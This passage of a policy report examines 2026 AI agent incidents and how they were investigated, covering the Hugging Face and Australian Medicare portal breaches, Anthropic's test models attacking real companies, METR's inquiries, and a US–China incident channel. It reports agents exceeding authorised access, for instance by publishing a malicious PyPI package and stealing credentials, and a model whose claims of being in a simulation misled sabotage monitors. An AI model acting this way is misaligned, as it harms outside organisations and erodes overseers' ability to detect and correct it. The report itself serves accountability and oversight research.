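This affects some findings more than others. The investigators counted messages mostly with ordinary text searches, which do not depend on a model's judgment, but the figure of 700 attackers relies on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people is affected most, because a sympathetic or dishonest model would be likely to leave out evidence of deception. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression from their own monitoring, which was still under way, but that monitoring is not an independent check.

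Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 suggests a partial remedy. Investigators could run an uninvolved open-weight model on the developer's premises, so that confidential transcripts don't go to a competitor. A weaker model might make more mistakes, but two models from different developers would be less likely to share a bias. More time would also help. The METR team thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

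### How independent was the inquiry?

Critics objected that the company under investigation had chosen the dates and questions, supplied the evidence and edited the result. The company could also decide whether to invite the same investigators after the next incident. Investigators who expect to need that invitation have a reason to be lenient toward the company, even if nobody asks them to be.

METR partly concedes this. Its investigators wrote that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgment while drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting the pressure, but readers cannot tell which passages it changed.

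There are good replies to some of the criticism. OpenAI let the investigators return twice, when it could have limited them to two days and a small selection of transcripts. It also supplied material that showed how incomplete its first selection had been, and made nine researchers available for detailed conversations. METR also argues that bringing in outsiders while a company is still investigating is very valuable, and that the exercise set a strong precedent. Six of the seven questions closely matched ones METR had proposed beforehand.

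The findings about the agents are credible, subject to the reservations about AI analysis. The investigation's scope is a more serious problem, because it excluded the missed warnings, the weak safeguards and the response, where OpenAI's staff and managers were most open to blame. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed a good deal about the missed warnings, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to check it.

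### What METR had asked for in July

METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Companies would log cases in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across major developers in a report that May.

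A full inquiry would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other conditions. Investigators would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with it. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggested narrower early inquiries to give the public the basic facts sooner. The August investigation was of this narrower kind.

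| What METR proposed for a full inquiry | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90 percent of the message board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
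| AI searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Retraining experiments that leave out parts of the data, to find the cause | Outside the scope |

Running the main model matters most for the excluded question of what else the agents would have done, because transcripts show only the situations that arose. With the model, investigators could change one condition at a time, for example by giving an agent a solvable task or an easy way to report a problem, and see whether it still joined an attack. OpenAI had a sound security reason to lock the model away, but an investigation agreement could require a developer to preserve such a model in a form that investigators can use under supervision.

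### How California and the EU treated the breach

California's reporting law did not apply. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law also covers some deception by models, but the state reached its view more than two weeks before METR published any evidence on deception.

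OpenAI later asked California to toughen the law, which it had once opposed (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The companies themselves had told the public about the breach, and a company with less to gain from openness could legally have kept quiet.

European officials said OpenAI privately told the European Commission about the breach before disclosing it publicly, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They said Anthropic also told the Commission before going public, after some of its models broke into three companies' systems during tests. The Commission was in contact with both companies, but in a private briefing officials learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

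It is less clear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the breach. The relevant duties in the EU's AI Act begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, was on the market. The rules might therefore have covered its role, though the agents were using a test version with fewer safeguards. Duties that begin at release do not cover internal testing of unreleased models, when developers may deliberately turn safeguards off.

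### The German wiki

In another case, outside researchers traced AI agents that had taken over a German-language wiki. The researchers worked without the developer's confirmation. Wikis normally keep a public edit history, which can show automated activity and when it happened. Learning why the agents chose the site requires matching those edits to the developer's logs, as OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their credentials.

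The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It was unclear which reporting duty the company was meeting. European deadlines depend on the kind of harm done, and nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. A near miss like this may have no reporting deadline, which leaves outside researchers to notice it first.

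## Deeper access and proposals for permanent investigators, September to December 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered METR much deeper access in autumn 2026 than OpenAI had allowed that summer. It agreed to an eight-week inquiry into break-ins by its own models, and in October it gave six METR staff members office space, company laptops and continuing access to its internal systems. No law required Anthropic to do either, so METR's access depended on the company's consent.

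### The break-ins Anthropic found in its own records

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents within a day. Anthropic suspended the tests and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. An outsider could hardly have started this inquiry, because Anthropic held the fullest record of the break-ins.

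The security company Irregular had built all the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online and attacked that instead. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

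Claude Mythos 5's actions worried Anthropic most. The model found a document telling a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To register, it needed an email address, and it tried to find money for a phone number before finding a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems.

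Anthropic's first review missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of test runs with internet access. The company found those runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR's outside inquiry. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but had no way to do so. It then attacked an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information.

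Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its cybersecurity tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. As in the OpenAI inquiry, a model reviewing transcripts from similar models may overlook behaviour it would judge reasonable.

### How the company's explanation changed

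In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that it blamed the faulty set-up more than the models' own tendencies. The models had been told they were offline, and their written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

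The company changed its mind after experiments that required running the models. Researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests the original had been explaining the evidence away.

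The reruns also weakened a reassuring finding the company had reported in July, that its newest model stopped its attack unprompted. In most reruns that model carried on, so the original stop may have been luck. But Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

METR and Redwood could not do experiments like these at OpenAI, because it had closed off access to its main model. Anthropic's inquiry was still one-sided, and the company chose which tests to run and how to rate the results. But the revised account is less flattering to Anthropic than the first, and the company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its interpretation of the worst case.

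Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but the behaviour did not become more common as training went on. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models misbehaved about 30 percent of the time across similar tests. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the tests may be weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

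Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitors also treated this as true. An outside investigator who uses AI to read transcripts could be misled in the same way.

### METR's inquiry into the four incidents

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR and the fourth incident on 9 September. The agreement allows METR to examine transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and to question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. OpenAI had restricted its investigators to a window of less than three weeks. In July, Anthropic had also discussed letting METR run the relevant models, which would allow METR to repeat the company's experiments or design its own.

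The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but the company could still end the inquiry by declining to renew the agreement, as Russia ended the joint mechanism in Syria.

METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR had said in July that a full inquiry would take weeks or months, so the wait alone is not suspicious.

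### The September promises and the White House accord

In an essay of 12 September calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for its rivals.

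At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the signatories. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

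РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, points out that the accord contains no clear instructions on how to conduct these reviews. A company could therefore satisfy the pledge with a narrow review by a firm it picked. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

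Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

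Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only confidential information to be redacted and did not seek approval over whole reports. By 8 October, one person familiar with the talks thought Anthropic's position had shifted.

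### What METR received in October

Anthropic announced the result on 15 October. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. A standing team like this could notice an incident as it happens, whereas the investigators at OpenAI arrived more than two weeks after the breach.

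METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR has similar publication rights but much deeper access.

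Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but kept the right to redact material on narrowly defined grounds. METR can tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material. This goes further than the general statement about missing information that OpenAI allowed.

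UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture (its internal design) as grounds for redaction, while NDTV describes the same three categories as off limits to METR altogether. The difference matters for an incident inquiry because METR can object to the removal of something it has read, but may not know what to ask for in records it has never seen. Legal privilege could be a particular problem, because a company whose outside experts work for its lawyers, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face breach, may be able to keep much of their analysis privileged.

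### An early example of heavy redaction

On 5 November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from the inquiry into the break-ins, but it shows how Anthropic handles findings it considers sensitive. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

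Anthropic removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might keep progress from accelerating further. Readers learn that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks but cannot check how it reached that view.

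Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was studying. The second reason is serious, but it aligns so closely with Anthropic's commercial interest that outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the redactions.

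An inquiry into an incident would probably face the same difficulty. It could usually publish the sequence of events without revealing much of commercial value, but the cause may lie in how the company trained the model, which is among its most valuable secrets. The Indian Express reported that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions in past reviews.

Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside evaluators should concentrate on getting evidence published. She thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. If she is right, a trusted evaluator's verdict is worth less than it would be in accounting,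 and other researchers need to see what the evaluator saw. The published Mythos 5 transcript meets that standard better than the November report does.

### What would happen if Anthropic ended the arrangement

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The article appeared a month before the October terms, but its objection still applies. Anthropic waived its veto over publication, and METR could presumably enforce that waiver while the agreement lasts. However, the waiver does not oblige Anthropic to keep supplying evidence, and The Indian Express reported that no legislation or agreed standard existed for these reviews. Bank supervisors, by contrast, get their powers from the law, and a bank cannot dismiss them because it dislikes a report.

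Ending METR's access would still harm Anthropic. Amodei made the promise publicly and under his own name, and METR has said it will describe the limits on its access in its reports, so the withdrawal would be hard to hide. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had reason both to avoid a quarrel with its best-known evaluator and to fear a damaging report. A gradual withdrawal would do Anthropic less harm than a sudden one. Staff could answer more slowly or call more documents privileged, and METR would have to decide when to complain.

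Gyges also doubts that METR is independent or large enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees are based. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. METR relies on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts free use of the companies' models.

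The objection about size is hard to answer for now, because six people cannot independently check a company whose own search covered 481 million transcripts. They will have to rely on AI tools and choose a few questions to pursue. The objection about social ties is weaker, because few people understand these models well enough to investigate them, and many of those who do will know someone at the companies. METR has also published findings that were awkward for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

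### Accenture's two roles

The conflict of interest is more obvious with Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to test models and their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the two companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years but had not settled how it would operate. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture will offer the same service to other developers.

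Accenture also makes money from Claude. Accenture and Anthropic jointly announced that Accenture would train about 30,000 staff on Claude and supply Anthropic's coding tool to tens of thousands of its developers. Amodei called this Anthropic's largest deployment. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, it would be criticising a product that its parent company installs for clients.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may well meet them. But the criteria are weak if a company can meet them while earning money from sales of the product it evaluates. Still, Accenture has a reputation to protect, and it may understand better than METR how businesses use Claude. It would be a reasonable choice for testing safeguards but a poor one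 for leading an accident inquiry, because the public has to believe the finding even if it clears Anthropic.

### Rivals, antitrust and a public board

None of these arrangements lets one developer investigate another. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so a joint inquiry by, say, Anthropic and OpenAI could raise legal questions. Each company might learn about the other's unreleased models and plans. They might also agree to delay some kind of development in response to the findings, which regulators could see as an agreement to compete less. Sharing a description of an attack carries much less antitrust risk than sharing product plans.

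An outside evaluator could reduce this risk by examining both companies' evidence and publishing only what is relevant to safety. Investigating an incident like the Hugging Face breach requires comparing records from at least two companies. The proposal to bar embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent them from comparing both developers' records when an incident involves two developers.

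A public board could investigate without a company's invitation. Senator Edward Markey has proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, and a bipartisan bill in November proposed a review board. Such a board could continue an investigation after a company stopped cooperating only if Congress let it compel evidence and protected its members from dismissal. The Cyber Safety Review Board had neither that power nor that protection.

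## Warnings between governments about AI incidents, June to December 2026

When a foreign company's AI agent breaks into a government's systems, that government may not know until the company tells it. Australia did not know that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a health data portal until OpenAI reported it in September 2026, nearly three months later. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they published almost nothing about how it would work.

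### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI later wrote that the agent had read internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

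Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, did not notice. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, when its staff went back through billions of test and training runs. In November the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on them for a detailed timeline. The main dates are these:

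| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also handles cybersecurity | 88 |
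| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

The first 54 days, more than half of the total delay, passed before OpenAI knew about the incident. The company then took another 29 days to write to Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. A hotline to a named contact could have saved most of those nine days. It could not have shortened the first 54 days, and it would have shortened the next 29 only if OpenAI had been willing to warn Australia before finishing its own inquiry.

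It is unclear whether any law required OpenAI to tell Australia. Albanese complained about the delay and the choice of mailbox, and his government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Australian law forbids breaking into computers, but that ban does not by itself require whoever caused a break-in to report it. California's reporting law would have helped little, because its thresholds are high and any report would have gone to a California state office.

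OpenAI published its own disclosure framework on 16 September, six days after the email. It puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* interprets this as allowing delay for security reasons. Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded to him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch".

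Albanese's department set up a taskforce to examine whether Australia's procedures and laws could cope with AI incidents. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which will draw on the taskforce's findings. The taskforce's remit also covers the government's failure to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Signals Directorate is helping with a separate forensic investigation. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent may also have affected three other government bodies, including the Institute of Health and Welfare.

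Australia has the server's records, while OpenAI has the agent's instructions and reasoning and says it is supplying technical information. Their accounts differ slightly. Services Australia said the agent had written files to an internal server, whereas OpenAI mentioned one small test file in its email. Investigators could probably settle this by comparing the two sets of records, but Australia can see OpenAI's records only if the company chooses to share them.

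### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Albanese could complain directly to Altman, and nobody in the Australian government seems to have suspected the United States of attacking Medicare. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing would immediately have to consider whether the United States was attacking them.

The American and Chinese governments had held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings describes the delegations as mismatched, with technical experts leading the American team and political and foreign policy officials on the Chinese side. The dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the dialogue was staffed. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026)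 recounts that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

This time the two countries held the talks within their economic and trade consultations, with the first round in the United States that September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led that round. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

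The White House published a fact sheet on the Washington summit late on 25 September, and China's foreign ministry issued its own statement the next day. According to the fact sheet, as quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, promised another exchange by November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the term does not limit the channel to systems more capable than people.

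The Chinese statement contains the same commitments but keeps the term "artificial intelligence". It is one page long and light on details, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that China "respects the US side's wording". The difference in wording has had little practical effect so far, because neither government has published a definition of the incidents the channel is for.

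Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China have also not said what a warning would have to contain. The published accounts mention no contacts, response times or duty on companies to tell their governments about incidents. Even the short 1963 memorandum on the Moscow–Washington line gave each government duties to carry out.

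American officials were also careful to limit what they had agreed to. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". These remarks don't rule out an incident channel, but they make it less likely that Washington will let Chinese officials examine an American company's records.

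### From the summit to early December

Bessent gave the fullest account of the channel's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, though he did not define "serious".

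EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that, as Bessent described it, each side would promptly warn the other about incidents involving its own models. This is more demanding than a line for complaints, because a government that sends a warning admits that something has gone wrong at home. A week after the speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

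Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

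The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and the two sides were preparing for it within the trade consultations, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that round took place or settled any of the open points. The earlier public statements include no agreed procedures or named contacts, so as of early December the channel is best treated as promised but not yet built.

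Holding the AI talks within the trade negotiations gives them the attention of senior officials but also exposes them to trade disputes. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in November China threatened countermeasures against new American limits on chip exports. China has stopped talks over unrelated disputes before. It suspended the military maritime meetings from August 2022 until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

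### What would set off a warning

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

The events of 2026 support Triolo on the order of these steps. A government can pass on only what it knows, and the companies learned of several break-ins weeks or months before anyone else. California's law would not have brought the Hugging Face breach to the state's attention, let alone Washington's. Domestic reporting would not have been enough in the Medicare case because OpenAI itself took 54 days to find the breach, so companies also have to search their own records promptly.

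Analysts disagree about which incidents would trigger a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover the Medicare breach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would probably exclude the Medicare breach. Chan's threshold would be easier for the governments to accept and would produce fewer false alarms, but they might use the channel so rarely that nobody would know whether it worked. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and warnings about near misses would give them occasions to form one.

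Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Her distinction makes sense for planning, but officials receiving a warning may not be able to tell which kind of incident it is.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so each government has reason to guard what it knows. He still thinks dialogue is useful for understanding risks and building confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has similarly modest hopes and would start by discussing how each country sees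 the risks.

### Why a warning is not an investigation

If an American company lost control of an agent and the agent began attacking Chinese servers, an American official could use the channel Bessent described to tell a Chinese counterpart what the agent was targeting and perhaps how to block it. That could prevent a lot of damage in the first hours. The Chinese official would still have to accept, without proof, that the attack was an accident.

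China could examine the servers to see what the agent had done. But Hugging Face, using only its own logs, had reached a different view of the agents' motive from the investigators who read the agents' reasoning. China would need similar records of the agent's reasoning, and above all the instructions people had given it, to tell a runaway test from an operation disguised as one. Soviet ships could check President Johnson's 1967 hotline message by watching the American aircraft, but outside observers cannot see an agent's instructions.

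The published American and Chinese accounts describe no arrangement for either side to share such evidence, examine it with the other or question the developer's staff. Triolo argues that an incident channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. That protection is difficult because the details that would make a warning believable could also reveal what an unreleased model can do or which software flaw it exploited. Governments can keep the channel open at lower risk by including less detail, but the other side then learns less about what happened.

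### A proposal for joint review

A short policy paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would add written reports to the warnings. Governments would report an AI incident if it:

- killed or seriously harmed more than one person,
- caused losses above $200,000, or
- seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour.

They would send a summary through existing secure contacts within 48 hours. It would include a model card (a developer's standard description of a model), the nature of the failure, its effects, whether anyone had contained it, and the next steps. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, with no penalties, because the paper's premise is that mistrust makes anything stricter unworkable. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports.

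The financial threshold is far below California's $1 billion, so the system could pick up incidents well short of a catastrophe. It would still exclude many near misses, and probably the Medicare breach, because a statistics portal is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The 48-hour deadline is also flawed because it runs from the incident itself. In the Medicare case, it would have passed more than seven weeks before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. California and New York avoid this by counting from when the developer learns of the incident.

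The joint group would bring the two countries closer to investigating together. Its members would understand the technology, much as the American and Soviet admirals at the yearly naval reviews understood how ships handle. But they would be reading summaries, and the paper gives them no right to see logs, rerun a model or interview staff. They would also work for competing companies, and some might have to judge their own employer's failure. The paper has no rule for when the American and Chinese members disagree, a problem that left the Korean armistice commission with two opposing accounts of the same gunfight. Because reporting is voluntary, a government could withhold reports of its worst incidents, and the group might never find out.

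## Designs that could keep AI investigations going after a party leaves

The proposed US–Chinese review of AI incidents would work only while both governments preferred staying to leaving. The most promising way for designers of an investigation to encourage parties to stay is probably to make it easier for the remaining parties to find out what happened on their own, because a party gains little by leaving an inquiry that can establish most of the facts without it.

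### A simple condition for staying

The following condition is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose full exposure in a joint investigation would cost a party C. If the party leaves, the others still uncover a share f of the damaging facts, which costs it fC. It also pays a penalty P, such as a fine or a damaged reputation. Finally, it loses the evidence it would have received about other parties' future incidents, worth V per period. Later periods matter less, so each counts for only d times as much as the one before, where d lies between 0 and 1. Starting from the next period, the lost evidence adds up to dV/(1−d). The party stays if:

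C ≤ fC + P + dV/(1−d)

Let C = 100, P = 10, V = 10 and d = 0.8. The lost future evidence is then worth 40. If the others can discover nothing alone (f = 0), the party loses 50 by leaving and 100 by staying, so it leaves. If they can discover 60 percent (f = 0.6), it loses 60 + 10 + 40 = 110 by leaving, so it stays. The two losses are equal at f = 0.5.

A good plan for investigating without the other party can help keep a joint body together even if nobody ever uses it. The Soviet Union could easily stay silent in 1983 because it secretly held the recorders from Korean Air Lines flight 007. After the Azerbaijan Airlines crash, other countries had the main evidence, and Russia stayed in the inquiry, perhaps partly because leaving would have hidden little.

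The same fallback can also give a party a reason to leave. If the others publish everything they find, a party that has left can still read it. With f still at 0.6, halving V to 5 cuts the cost of leaving to 90, so the party leaves. If the fallback depends on what the party hands over during the joint phase, f rises with every day of cooperation, and a party that expects bad findings has reason to leave early.

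Findings that a party can dismiss as partisan also hurt it less. If outsiders give a one-sided report only 70 percent of the weight of a joint one, an f of 0.6 has the effect of 0.42, and the party loses 92 by leaving. Impatience also weakens the incentive to stay. A company racing its rivals might have a d of 0.5, which makes the future evidence worth only 10, and f would then have to reach 0.8 to keep the company from leaving.

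The condition omits a lot, including that parties seldom know C in advance and sometimes leave for reasons unrelated to the findings, as North Korea did when it disputed a South Korean general's credentials.

### What developers, deployers and outsiders can establish

The size of f depends on what evidence the remaining parties can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigators by their access to the system.

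| Investigator | Usual evidence | What the investigator can establish | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (white box) | Weights, training data and logs | Whether the cause lay in the model or its training | High |
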